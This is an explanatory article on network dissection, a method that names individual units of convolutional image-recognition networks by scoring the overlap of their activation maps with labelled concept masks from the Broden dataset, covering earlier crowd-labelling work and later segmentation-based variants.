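# Network dissection: matching single units of image-recognition networks to visual concepts

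## Convolutional units and the problem of naming what they respond to

Network dissection is a method for naming what individual units in image-recognition networks respond to. These networks classify a photograph as, for example, "kitchen" or "bicycle" by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains dozens to thousands of units, which are small pattern-matchers learned during training rather than designed by people. For each unit, the method compares the places in images where the unit is strongly active with the places where people have marked concepts such as lamps, stripes or grass. It then gives the unit the name of the best-matching concept if the match is good enough.

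Four papers with overlapping authors, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed this work. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) asked online workers to name what units responded to in a network trained only to classify scenes, and many of the names were of objects. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers with an automatic score. It was posted in April 2017 and presented that summer at CVPR, a computer vision conference. An extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), came out in a journal in 2018 and covered more networks and training conditions. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Bau, Zhu and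 colleagues (2020) revised the scoring, applied it to networks that generate images, and switched units off to find out what the network could no longer do.

### Units, activation maps and receptive fields

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer processes such a grid with filters. A filter is a small block of weights, set by training. The layer lays the filter over one patch of its input, multiplies each input value by the weight on top of it, adds up the products and a constant, and (in the networks discussed here) replaces a negative result with zero. Then it moves the same filter a step along and does the same again, until it has covered the whole input. For filter $k$ at position $p$, leaving the size of the step aside, the result is

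$$A_k(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{d} w_{k,c,d}\; x_c(p+d)\Big)$$

where $x_c$ is the $c$-th grid of input values, $d$ runs over the offsets that the filter covers, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b_k$ come from training. The grid of results $A_k$ is the filter's activation map: one value per position, high where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The next layer takes the maps of all the filters as its input grids, so from the second layer on a filter combines patterns instead of raw colours.

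Here, a unit is one filter together with the map it produces. Many papers call this a neuron, which can mislead because other papers count each position in each map as a separate neuron.

AlexNet, for example, has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, and 1,376 convolutional units in the sense used here. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) presented the network and revived interest in convolutional networks. The paper's figure of 500,000 neurons makes sense only if each unit is counted separately at every position. The table combines layer sizes from Zhou and colleagues (2014) with measurements on a near-identical network from *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (Long, Zhang and Darrell, 2014), for an input image 227 pixels on a side.

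| Layer | Units | Activation map | Step between positions | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 55×55 | 4 pixels | 11×11 pixels |
| conv2 | 256 | 27×27 | 8 pixels | 51×51 pixels |
| conv3 | 384 | 13×13 | 16 pixels | 99×99 pixels |
| conv4 | 384 | 13×13 | 16 pixels | 131×131 pixels |
| conv5 | 256 | 13×13 | 16 pixels | 163×163 pixels |

For each photograph, a unit of conv5 produces a 13×13 map of 169 values. Neighbouring values correspond to points 16 pixels apart in the photograph, so the map's 13 columns span 12 × 16 = 192 pixels and leave a margin of 17 pixels on either side.

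Each value depends on much more of the photograph than the point it belongs to. The region that can influence a unit's value at one position is called the receptive field, and it grows from layer to layer. A conv5 filter covers 3×3 positions of the layer below. Those positions lie 16 pixels apart, so the field extends 16 pixels further in every direction than in conv4, growing from 131 pixels across to 163. For the central position of the map, that is about half the area of the photograph. The fields of two positions side by side share 147 of their 163 columns. In a corner of the map, the field extends past the edge of the photograph and contains only 99×99 of its pixels.

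Even with fields this large, a high value at one position does in practice indicate roughly where the pattern is in the image, because pixels near the middle of the field have most of the influence. Zhou and colleagues measured this in 2014 by covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels at about 5,000 locations per image and recording how much a unit's activation changed each time. For the layer that directly follows conv5 and shrinks its maps, the theoretical field is 195 pixels across, but the region that affected the activation averaged about 72 pixels across. Network dissection relies on this concentration of influence because it uses the activation map to locate patterns.

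### The networks and what they learned from

Four later architectures recur beside AlexNet.

- VGG-16, by Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, has 13 convolutional layers with 3×3 filters throughout, followed by three fully connected ones. Its convolutional units number 4,224, of which 512 sit in the last convolutional layer.
- GoogLeNet, by Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, has 22 layers. Most of them belong to "Inception modules", which run filters of several sizes side by side and stack the resulting maps, 1,024 of them in the final module.
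- ResNet-152, by He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, reaches 152 layers with shortcut connections that add the input of a block of layers to its output, so that the block has to learn only a correction. Its last block puts out 2,048 maps.
- DenseNet-161, a variant of the design by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, feeds each layer the maps of all preceding layers in its block, stacked instead of added. The specification in Apache MXNet's *Source code for mxnet.gluon.model_zoo.vision.densenet* starts from 96 maps, adds 48 per layer and halves the total between blocks, which comes to 2,208 maps at the end.

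All five networks date from 2012 to 2016. Transformers, a different architecture, have since replaced convolutional networks in part of the field, so the original measurements were made on an older generation of networks.

The labelled training data came from two collections, ImageNet and Places. ImageNet centres on objects. The version used here has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, and each label names the object in the picture. Places centres on scenes, with classes such as kitchen, living room and coast, and has two versions, Places205 (2.4 million images, 205 classes) and Places365 (1.6 million images, 365 classes). Its labels name the scene, such as a bedroom, but not the objects in it, such as the bed. Bau and colleagues compared versions of the same architecture, each trained from scratch on one of these sets, so they could separate the effect of the data from the effect of the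 design. They also included versions of AlexNet that had learned without human labels, for instance by restoring colour to grey images.

### Naming units by looking at images

Units in the first layer are easy to name. Their filters apply directly to the image's colour values, so one can display the weights as small pictures, which show edges at various angles and contrasts between opposite colours. A deeper filter's weights apply to the maps that other filters produce, and a person learns almost nothing from seeing them displayed.

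To work out what a unit responds to, researchers usually looked at the images that activated it most. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), for example, in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, took about 10 million image regions that the network had not trained on and computed one unit's activation on each. They sorted the regions by activation, removed near-duplicates that overlapped a higher-scoring region, and displayed the top 16. The reader then looks for what the 16 have in common. For some units in an AlexNet-type network this was obvious, such as people, text or red blobs. Another unit responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots, which makes it hard to name. The main text showed six of the 256 units, which the researchers had picked as representative.

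Other groups traced a unit's activation back to the pixels that caused it, or generated images that activated the unit as strongly as possible. Both methods produced pictures that, as Bau and colleagues put it, "themselves must be interpreted".

Zhou and colleagues made interpretation more systematic in their 2014 study. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, viewed the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit, with everything outside the active region masked. Each worker described the common theme in their own words, crossed out the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple colours and lines to whole scenes. The unit's precision was the share of images that fit the theme.

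Human evaluation works for one small network. At 60 images per unit, the 1,376 convolutional units of AlexNet already require about 83,000 image judgements. ResNet-152 has about 72,000 filters, not counting those on the shortcuts, so getting a single opinion on each unit would take more than four million judgements. Its last block alone has 2,048 output maps, eight times the number in AlexNet's conv5. Bau and colleagues also wanted to compare two dozen networks, some of them at many stages of training. Zhou and colleagues said they moved to an automatic method because human evaluation does not scale to networks the size of ResNet.

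Comparing networks is the harder problem, because what the 2014 precision measures depends on the word the worker chose. The same unit might score 80% as "car" and 95% as "thing with wheels", and the procedure doesn't specify which to write down. All 60 images are also among those that activate the unit most strongly, so a unit could have a precision of 100% and still fail to respond to nine out of ten cars.

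Earlier work had also given a reason to distrust the names altogether. It had reported that the images that maximise a random combination of a layer's units seem to share a theme just as often as the images that maximise a single unit. Bau and colleagues treated this as the default assumption to test. If it held, the names would reflect people's ability to find themes more than anything special about single units.

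### One unit, one concept

Network dissection tests whether a single unit matches a single human concept. A concept here is a named visual category (a colour, texture, material, object part, object or scene) for which images with marked examples exist. Bau and colleagues define the interpretability of a network's internal representation as its alignment with a set of such concepts. They measure it by collecting labelled images, recording where each unit is active, and scoring how much those areas overlap with the areas marked for each concept. They use the same concepts and scoring method for every network, and no person has to choose a word to describe what a unit responds to.

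The 2017 paper calls a representation "disentangled" if it "aligns its variables with a meaningful factorization of the underlying problem structure". The variables are the units, and the factorisation is any breakdown of the problem that makes sense to people. Recognising a bedroom, for example, involves beds, lamps and windows, so a disentangled layer would have a separate unit for each. Zhou and colleagues use a looser description, units with a semantic interpretation such as a face, a wheel or the colour green. In a fully disentangled layer, every unit would match exactly one concept. The 2017 paper instead assumes that inner layers spread some of their information over several units, and cites earlier findings that a concept often corresponds to a combination of units. It measures how disentangled a layer is.

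Under this definition, a concept that a network represents well but spreads thinly over five units does not count toward the layer's interpretability. "Meaningful" also means meaningful to people, so a unit that responds perfectly consistently to a pattern counts as uninterpretable if there is no word for that pattern.

Interpretability in this sense is separate from accuracy, which depends only on the network's final answers. The 2014 networks, for instance, named the right object class for 57.4% of ImageNet test images and the right scene class for 50.0% of Places test images, but these figures don't measure what a unit in conv5 responds to. Two networks can be equally accurate even if only one has units that are easy to name. Suppose one unit is active on lamps, with value $a$, and another on beds, with value $b$. If two new units with values $a+b$ and $a-b$ replace them, the next layer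 can recover $a$ as half the sum of the new values and $b$ as half their difference. With suitably adjusted weights, the network then gives the same answer to every image, but both units respond to lamps and beds, so neither can be named after just one of them. Ordinary training doesn't penalise the mixed version, so we need some other explanation for why a trained network would ever have the unmixed one.

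The question also differs from the one behind saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a particular decision. Bau and colleagues (2020) distinguish between *where* a network looks and *what* it is looking for. A saliency map for the classification "bedroom" may highlight the lamp, but it doesn't show whether any part of the network responds to lamps in general or only to bright round things near a wall.

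Bau (2017), in a blog note also titled *Network Dissection*, described the work as following from the idea that the first step towards improving something is to measure it. By counting the matched concepts in each layer, researchers can test which architectures and training tasks raise or lower that count, much as they already did with accuracy.

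## Object detectors inside networks trained only on scenes

Network dissection grew out of an observation that Zhou and colleagues made in 2014. In the last convolutional layer of their scene network, more than half of the units each responded mainly to one kind of object, such as buildings, lamps or people.

The researchers chose scenes because the intermediate steps of recognising a scene are fairly clear, at least in terms of what they might be. The steps for recognising an object are less clear. People have words for the eyes, nose and mouth of a face, but a network could divide the face in many other ways and recognise it equally well. A bedroom contains a bed, a lamp and a window in a loose arrangement, and the same objects turn up in other rooms. If a network trained on scenes develops units that detect whole objects, an observer can recognise them as object detectors.

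### Two networks with one design

The study compared two AlexNet networks, one trained on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet and the other on the 205 scene classes of Places205. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016, *Places*) built the scene collection by querying image search engines with scene names combined with 696 adjectives, such as "messy" and "sunny". Crowd workers then accepted or rejected each photograph as an example of a given scene.

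Training on scenes improved accuracy on the Places test images. The scene network reached 50.0%, while a simple classifier using the object network's activations reached 40.8%. To find where in the networks the difference arises, Zhou and colleagues ran about 200,000 images through both, roughly half of them of objects and half of scenes. For each layer, they took the 100 images with the highest average activation. The networks were still similar in pool2, an early layer, where 55 of the object network's 100 images and 47 of the scene network's came from ImageNet. In fc7, the last layer before the class scores, the figures were 78 and 24.

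Most of the other results concern pool5, the step after conv5. It keeps only the highest value in each small neighbourhood of an activation map. This shrinks the maps from 13×13 to 6×6 but leaves the same 256 units.

### Removing what the classification can do without

Before looking at units, the researchers asked which parts of a photograph the scene network needs. They divided a correctly classified photograph into segments and removed the one whose loss least reduced the score for the correct scene. They kept removing segments this way until the network gave a wrong answer. The segments left at that point are roughly the minimum the network needs to recognise the scene.

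The first version of the experiment used segments chosen by software. The second used photographs from the SUN database, in which people had outlined and named the objects, so that the objects that remained could be identified and counted.

| Scene | Objects kept, as a share of the minimal images |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Art gallery | paintings 81%, pictures 58% |
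| Amusement park | carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
| Bookstore | bookcase 96%, books 96%, shelves 96% |

So the classification of a bedroom depends heavily on the pixels of the bed. But this is weaker evidence for object recognition than it looks. In the SUN version, every segment is an object, so whatever survives has to be an object. The version with automatic segments also tended to keep the region of the bed, which slightly strengthens the evidence. Still, a network that responded only to the texture of bedspreads would keep the bed too. The procedure also can't show whether any single unit responds to beds, because it doesn't examine the inside of the network.

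### Measuring the region that a unit responds to

Naming a unit from photographs requires knowing which part of each photograph activated it. The theoretical receptive field is a poor guide because at pool5 it covers most of the image. Zhou and colleagues therefore used the occlusion test mentioned earlier, covering one small patch of an image at a time and recording the change in a unit's activation.

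For each unit, the researchers selected the images that activated it most strongly. They covered part of each image with a patch of random values and moved the patch in steps of three pixels. On an image 227 pixels wide, this gives 73 positions in each direction, or 5,329 altered copies. They mapped how much the unit's activation changed at each position, with high values where covering the image made a large difference. They then centred each map on the position of the unit's highest activation and averaged the maps over all the selected images. Without centring, the average would be blurred, because an object such as a lamp appears in different places in different photographs.

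The table gives the width of the field in pixels. The last column compares the areas for the scene network.

| Layer | Theory | Scene network | Object network | Measured area as share of theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 | 88% |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 31% |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 21% |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 | 14% |

These sizes are nearly the same in the two networks, which suggests that the architecture determines them more than the training data does. They also vary between units within a layer, with a standard deviation of 20 pixels at pool5 of the scene network.

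Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, later explained why the gap widens with depth. A pixel near the centre of the field can influence the unit by many more routes through the layers than a pixel at the edge. In a one-dimensional stack of five layers with filters three positions wide, the central input value reaches the output by 51 routes and each outermost value by one. If all weights are equal, influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. With $n$ such layers, the width of the curve grows as $\sqrt{n}$ while the theoretical field grows as $n$, so the share of the field with much influence shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Trained networks don't have equal weights, and Luo and colleagues found that training widens the effective field. In one network with a theoretical field of 505 pixels, the effective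 field grew from about 100 pixels to about 150.

Zhou and colleagues used the measured receptive fields to cut out the region of each photograph that had activated the unit, then showed these cut-outs to the crowd workers.

### What the workers found

The workers then named each unit's theme and crossed out the images that didn't fit, as described above. To catch careless work, the researchers added three images with strongly negative scores for the unit, which a worker had to cross out before submitting. The researchers counted a theme as reliable if its precision was at least 75%, meaning that at least 45 of the 60 images fit. About 60% of the units in each layer met this threshold.

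Zhou's slides, *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, show some of the pool5 units. Workers labeled unit 13 "lamps" with 84% precision, unit 77 "legs" with 96% and unit 76 "ocean" with 93%. Unit 112, "pool table", reached only 70%, which was below the threshold.

In both networks the early layers had mostly units for colours, lines and textures, and the later layers had more units for objects and scenes. Surprisingly, the scene network had more object units than the object network. According to Zhou's slides, 151 of the scene network's 256 pool5 units responded to objects, compared with 59 in the object network. The 2014 paper reports that 115 units in the scene network do not detect objects, which would leave 141 that do. The difference of ten is unexplained, but it is small compared with the gap between the networks. *Interpreting Deep Visual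 Representations*, a set of slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, reports that the automatic score later gave the same ordering for AlexNet, with 81 object units in the scene network and 49 in the object network.

Many objects had several detectors. Fifteen units detected buildings, and nine detected people. The nine differed in the size of the figures they responded to or in what the people were doing. Each of the six lamp units responded to a particular type of lamp. In the object network, 23 units responded to dogs or parts of dogs, which is consistent with the many animal classes in ImageNet.

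The study does not establish that scene labels themselves produce object units. It compared only one trained network of each kind, and the scene network had also seen twice as many images as the object-trained network, sorted into a fifth as many classes. In 2015, MIT News' *Object recognition for free* reported that the group was retraining the scene network from scratch to see whether detectors for the same objects would reappear.

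The role of the remaining 115 units is unclear. Zhou and colleagues suggested that training was incomplete, or that these units represent textures and parts that complement the objects. Antonio Torralba, a senior author on the study, told MIT News that they might respond to pieces "that we don't know how to name". Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley who was not involved, found this the most exciting possibility, since object recognition normally covers only things that have names.

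### Why these objects

The network had units for buildings and lamps but none for many other things in its training photographs. Zhou and colleagues considered two explanations. The network might develop units for whatever appears most often in the photographs, or for whatever helps to tell scenes apart. The first explanation would favor a unit for walls, but the second would not, because walls appear in nearly every indoor photograph and so hardly help to distinguish a bedroom from a kitchen.

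To compare the explanations, they used 8,220 fully annotated SUN photographs from the same 205 scene categories, none of which was in the training set. They matched the workers' free descriptions to SUN's object names by hand and then computed three numbers for each object class:

- the number of pool5 units that workers had named after it;
- the number of times it occurs in the annotated photographs;
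- the number of scene categories for which it is the most informative object, meaning that it does better than any other object class at identifying the scene.

The number of units correlated at 0.54 with frequency and 0.84 with informativeness. If these are ordinary linear correlations, frequency accounts for about 29% of the variation in the number of units and informativeness for about 71%.

This is decent evidence that frequency is not the full explanation. The researchers also worked out informativeness from human annotations alone, without using the network, so their method of inspecting the units could not have produced the match. But the two explanations overlap, because an object has to be reasonably common before it can be the best clue to many scenes. Zhou and colleagues did not report how much informativeness adds once frequency is held fixed. A few objects with many units, such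 as buildings, could also account for much of the figure. Some other property may explain both numbers. For example, large objects with a consistent look could be easier for a network to learn and also better clues for a classifier. A direct test, which the 2014 study did not include, would be to regroup the scene categories so that beds no longer help to distinguish them, retrain the network and count the bed units again.

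A later example does fit the idea that networks form units for useful objects. Bau and colleagues (2020) examined a VGG-16 network trained on 365 scene categories, including five related to aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway). Airplane was not one of the labels, but one unit responded to airplanes. Its peak activation alone distinguished ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

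A correlation also cannot show that the network uses its object units, because a unit could respond to lamps and have no effect on the final answer. To test this, Bau and colleagues forced units of the last convolutional layer to output zero and measured how well the network still told ski resorts from all other scenes. With all 512 units in place, it was right 81.4% of the time. Removing the four units that mattered most, which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered accuracy to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to guessing. Accuracy over all 365 categories barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) had earlier reported a similarly concentrated effect from removing a single unit, which lowered accuracy by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms.

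These experiments show that scene classification relies on such units, but not why training produced units for these particular objects. The two correlations address that question.

### The limits of naming by hand

Crowd work costs more for larger networks, and the cost has to be paid again after every training run. A retrained network has new units, so the old names no longer apply and workers have to name the units again.

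Another difficulty with free descriptions is that people do not always agree on them. This affected the group's reuse of the 2014 names as a standard for its automatic method. Three workers had written a phrase for each unit and rated their confidence. In the journal version of network dissection, Zhou and colleagues report that they kept the most common phrase, or the most confident one if the workers disagreed, and asked other workers whether it was valid. Of the scene network's 1,376 convolutional units, 882 passed. In conv5, 194 of 256 passed, and 114 of those had object names. The earlier counts were 141 and 151 for the same units, since pool5 only condenses the maps of conv5. Agreement also depended on the layer. When Bau and colleagues (2017) had a second group of workers judge the validated phrases, the workers accepted 91% of them in conv5 but 76% in conv2.

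Two different names for the same unit can also both be right. Workers described one conv4 unit as "horizontal lines", while the automatic method labelled it "crosswalk". Free-text descriptions come with no rule for deciding whether these are one concept or two, so nobody can count exactly how many concepts a layer covers.

A unit's top 60 images, just 0.03% of a set of 200,000, can also be misleading. *Interpretable Representation Learning for Visual Intelligence* (Zhou, 2018) describes a weighted mix of units whose top images all seem to show heads, although the match with heads is less consistent over the whole dataset. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) later made this a central objection to the precision measure. It cites a unit with 98% precision whose top 60 images included only 59 of the 1,241 monarch butterflies.

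Zhou and colleagues had good reason to use people in 2014. No dataset then had labels for everything from edges and colours to whole scenes, and some units respond to things that annotators would rarely mark, such as the top two-thirds of a face. A person sees at once what such images have in common, whereas an automatic method would need someone to have marked the concept, pixel by pixel, in enough photographs to test every unit against it.

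## The Broden dataset

Bau and colleagues built the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, or Broden, for network dissection by combining five existing image collections. Slides by Zhou and colleagues give its size as 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. For most concepts, Broden contains masks, which mark each pixel of an image as belonging to the concept or not. Network dissection can only name a unit after a concept that is in Broden.

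### Where the labels come from

ADE, a collection of scene photographs, has the largest range of labels. It supplies the scene names and outlines of objects and their parts. Parts can have parts too, such as the handle on a car door. Pascal-Context and Pascal-Part annotate photographs from PASCAL VOC 2010, an object-recognition benchmark, and add more objects and parts. OpenSurfaces supplies materials. The Describable Textures Dataset contains images of patterns, sorted by adjectives such as "swirly".

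The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released labels colours automatically. It rounds each pixel's red, green and blue values to one of 32 levels, then looks up the most likely of eleven common colour names for that combination, using probabilities that earlier research had estimated from Google Images. The label depends only on that pixel, so a white wall in shadow can be labelled grey.

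The table shows the six categories, with examples from Bau and colleagues.

| Category | Concepts | Example | Source | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | street | ADE | 38 |
| Object | 584 | flower | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| Part | 234 | headboard | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 |
| Material | 32 | metal | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | swirly | Describable Textures | 140 |
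| Colour | 11 | pink | automatic | 59,250 |

The average number of images per concept varies widely between categories. A typical colour occurs in 94% of all images, because a single brown pixel is enough to make an image an example of brown. Scenes have the lowest average, at 38 images each. Each image has at most one scene label, so the 468 scenes together cover about 17,800 images, or 28% of the dataset.

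### Merging the labels

The five collections use different words for the same things. Bau and colleagues wanted each concept to correspond to one English word, so they applied four rules.

- They joined labels that share a synonym. "Aeroplane" and "airplane" became one concept, as did "shrub" and "bush". A comment in the code explains that someone went through the candidate pairs by hand and accepted those that seemed unambiguous.
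- They ignored words for position, such as "left" and "top". A left arm and a right arm are both examples of "arm".
- They barred 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car".
- They kept only labels with at least 10 images.

The third rule prevents accidental mergers. If "wheel" were an accepted name for both a bicycle and a steering wheel, the first rule would put the two under one label, together with actual wheels. The code bars particular pairs of words, so, for example, it removes "can" from the names for a toilet but keeps it as the name for a tin can.

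The minimum of 10 images is low. Whether a unit matches one of the rarest concepts can depend on a handful of photographs.

One pixel can have several labels. Bau and colleagues give the example of a black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg". In Broden, this pixel belongs to three concepts:

- the object "cat", which also covers cats from the other collections;
- the part "leg", without the position or the animal;
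- the colour "black", from the automatic lookup.

If a unit is active at this pixel, the pixel counts as a match for all three concepts and as an error for every other object, part and colour. The unit's name depends on the rest of its active region. If it is also active on black shoes and black cars, "black" will fit better than "cat". The pixel doesn't affect the unit's scores for scenes, materials or textures, because those labels come from other collections.

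### Why the category counts do not match the total

The concept counts in the table add up to 1,376, which is 179 more than the reported total of 1,197. Neither the 2017 paper nor the journal version by Zhou and colleagues explains the difference. AlexNet also has 1,376 convolutional units, but this is a coincidence.

The likely reason is that some names belong to more than one category. A door, for instance, can be an object in a room or a part of a car. The code assigns such a name to the category where it covers the most area. The table would count "door" twice, but the total would include it only once.

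If this is right, the duplicates must all be among the 897 entries for objects, parts, materials and textures. Scenes and colours can't share a name with anything else because the code adds a suffix to their names, which keeps the colour orange separate from the fruit, for example.

### Labels that cover the whole image

Scenes and textures have no outlines, so their labels cover the whole image. If a photograph shows a coast, every pixel in it counts as "coast", including the sky and the people on the beach. This affects the score, intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that the unit's active region and the concept's mask share, divided by the number that at least one of them covers.

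Suppose a unit is active on the waves in every photograph of a coast and nowhere else, and the waves fill a tenth of each photograph. The unit distinguishes coasts from other scenes perfectly, but its IoU with "coast" is only 0.1 because that label covers the entire image.

Whole-image masks also put scene names at a disadvantage against object names. Suppose that beds fill 30% of each bedroom photograph and occur nowhere else, and that a unit is active on two-thirds of each bed. Its IoU is 0.67 with "bed" but 0.2 with "bedroom", so it is named "bed". That name is reasonable here, but a unit that responds to the bed in one bedroom and the curtains in the next may be a better indicator of bedrooms than of any object, and its IoU with "bedroom" will still be low.

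Most images lack labels for some categories. A photograph from ADE may show a striped shirt but have no label for the stripes. If the score for "striped" included this photograph, a unit that correctly responded to the stripes would get a lower score. Bau and colleagues avoid this by computing each concept's score only on images that have at least one label from the concept's category.

This makes the score fairer, but it narrows the test for textures. The score uses at most about 6,600 images (47 textures with an average of 140 images each), from a collection made to illustrate patterns. The method doesn't test whether the unit also responds to stripes on shirts, or whether it responds just as strongly to unstriped shirts.

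The scores compared to name a unit come from different sets of images. Zhou and colleagues describe a conv4 unit in the scene network that people named "windows" and the automatic method named "chequered". Both names are understandable, since a grid of window panes looks chequered. But the score for "chequered" comes from images of patterns and the score for "windows" comes from photographs with labelled objects, so a higher score for "chequered" doesn't show that the unit responds more strongly to chequered patterns than to windows when an image contains both.

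### What the vocabulary leaves out

Broden has no label for the corner of a room, only for the walls, ceiling and floor that meet there. A unit that responds to corners would overlap with a small part of each of their masks and match none of them well. Network dissection labels a unit only if its best IoU exceeds 0.04. It counts any other unit as uninterpretable, even if a person could name the unit's pattern.

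Broden also lacks combinations of concepts. A wooden stool leg involves a material, an object and a part, but each Broden concept corresponds to a single word. The closest match would be "leg", which also includes the legs of people and cats. If stool legs make up 2% of leg pixels, a unit that covers exactly the stool legs has an IoU of 0.02 with "leg" and gets no label. If they make up 5%, the same unit gets the label "leg", which is far too broad.

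A low score can therefore mean that the unit responds to nothing in particular, or that it responds to something Broden doesn't include. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only as well as its dataset, and they planned to add more concepts in later versions.

The gaps may also affect comparisons between networks. Broden's scene labels and many of its object labels come from photographs of scenes, which resemble the training images of the Places networks but suit the ImageNet networks less well. For example, the 2014 network has many dog units, but the code lists only "domestic dog" and "canis familiaris" as synonyms for "dog", and no breeds. Two units that respond to different breeds would at best both be named "dog", and a count of distinct concepts would include "dog" only once. This could make networks trained on objects look less interpretable than they are, although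 the size of the effect is unclear.

A later paper, *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, organizes its concepts with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a taxonomy, and comes with an extended version of Broden. A taxonomy can relate "cat" and "dog" to a broader concept such as "animal", which would suit a unit that responds to both. It doesn't help identify a unit that responds to the corners of rooms, because someone would still have to label the corners in the images. Methods that describe units in free text don't need a fixed list of concepts.

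### Masks from a segmentation model

In the 2020 version of the method, Bau and colleagues replaced the human-made masks with the output of Unified Perceptual Parsing, a segmentation model trained on ADE that predicts what each pixel of an image shows. They again assigned the colours automatically.

A model can produce masks for any image, so the researchers no longer needed photographs that people had annotated. They tested their scene classifier on the 36,500 validation photographs of Places365. They also tested image-generating networks on the generated images themselves, which had no human masks. Since the model checks each image for every concept, the researchers could compute all the scores on the same images.

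The new vocabulary has 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours. These total 1,823, although the paper elsewhere gives 1,825. It no longer includes scenes or textures, so a unit that would have been labelled "striped" in 2017 must now match another concept or go unlabelled. This makes it hard to compare the number of labelled units between the two versions.

For each object class, Bau and colleagues added four synthetic parts: the top, bottom, left and right halves of the object. These account for 1,340 of the 1,452 parts, and the other 112 are ordinary. The halves restore the positions that the 2017 rules had removed. They also provide labels for units that respond to regions with no common name, such as the upper half of a bus.

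The method finds the halves by drawing a box around each connected region of an object's pixels and dividing the box in two. This works well for a single bus. But if the pixels of two people touch, they form one region, and its left half may be an entire person.

The larger problem is the model's accuracy. Its own mean IoU is 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials. These figures are averages over classes, so the model may do much better on common objects than on rare ones, but the reference masks for many objects must still be poor.

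A made-up example shows how this affects a unit's score. Suppose an object covers 1,000 pixels, and a unit is active on 300 of them and on 100 pixels elsewhere. With a perfect mask, the unit's IoU is 300/1,100, or 0.27. Now suppose the model's mask covers only 400 of the object's pixels, plus 700 pixels outside the object. The mask's IoU with the object is 400/1,700, or 0.24, close to the reported average. If the unit is active on 30% of those 400 pixels, the same share as for the whole object, and on none of the 700 wrong ones, it shares 120 pixels with the mask. Its IoU falls to 120/1,380, or 0.09.

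This unit would keep its label, but a weaker unit might not. If a unit is active on 120 of the object's pixels and 100 other pixels, its IoU falls from 0.11 to 0.04, just below the cut-off.

Errors can also raise a score. If the segmentation model often mistakes mirrors for windows and a unit responds to both, the unit's activity on mirrors counts in favour of the name "window" when it should count against it. Such shared mistakes are plausible because both models learn from photographs, where mirrors and windows look alike. Errors can also change which name a unit gets, because the name comes from the highest-scoring concept and the segmentation model is much more accurate on materials than on objects. A unit that fits "wood" and "table" about equally well is more likely to be named "wood".

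Testing units on labels that people made can show how much these errors matter. Bau and colleagues tested the airplane unit described earlier on ImageNet, where it distinguished airplanes well from other objects even though its IoU with the model's airplane masks was only 9.0%. This unit's name, at least, doesn't depend on the model's masks alone.

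## Scoring a unit against a concept

To score a unit, network dissection treats its active regions as an attempt to outline a concept and measures how well they match the concept's masks in Broden. Bau and colleagues run every Broden image through the network once, with no further training, and then carry out these steps for each unit $k$:

1. Collect the activation map $A_k(x)$ for every image $x$.
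2. Find the activation threshold $T_k$, the value that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in all images, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
3. Enlarge each map to the resolution of the concept masks. The result is $S_k(x)$.
4. Mark every pixel where $S_k(x) \ge T_k$. These pixels form the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$.
5. Compare $M_k(x)$ with the mask $L_c(x)$ of each concept $c$ and compute the IoU.
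6. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that this IoU exceeds 0.04.

A unit that passes the last step counts as a detector for its concept. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that its detectors match, which Bau and colleagues call the number of unique detectors.

### From activation map to mask

For a conv5 unit in AlexNet, the second step covers 169 positions in each of 63,305 images, or about 10.7 million values. Around 53,500 of them are above the threshold, which averages less than one position per image, but the active positions can be spread very unevenly. If a unit responds to something that appears in 5% of the images, it can be active at 17 of the 169 positions in each of those images and at none in the rest.

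Since every unit has its own threshold, the scale of its values doesn't matter. A unit with values up to 100 marks as many positions as a unit with values up to 1. The drawback is that every unit marks 0.5% of positions, even if it responds to something much rarer. If what it responds to fills only 0.1% of positions, at least four-fifths of the positions it marks will show something else.

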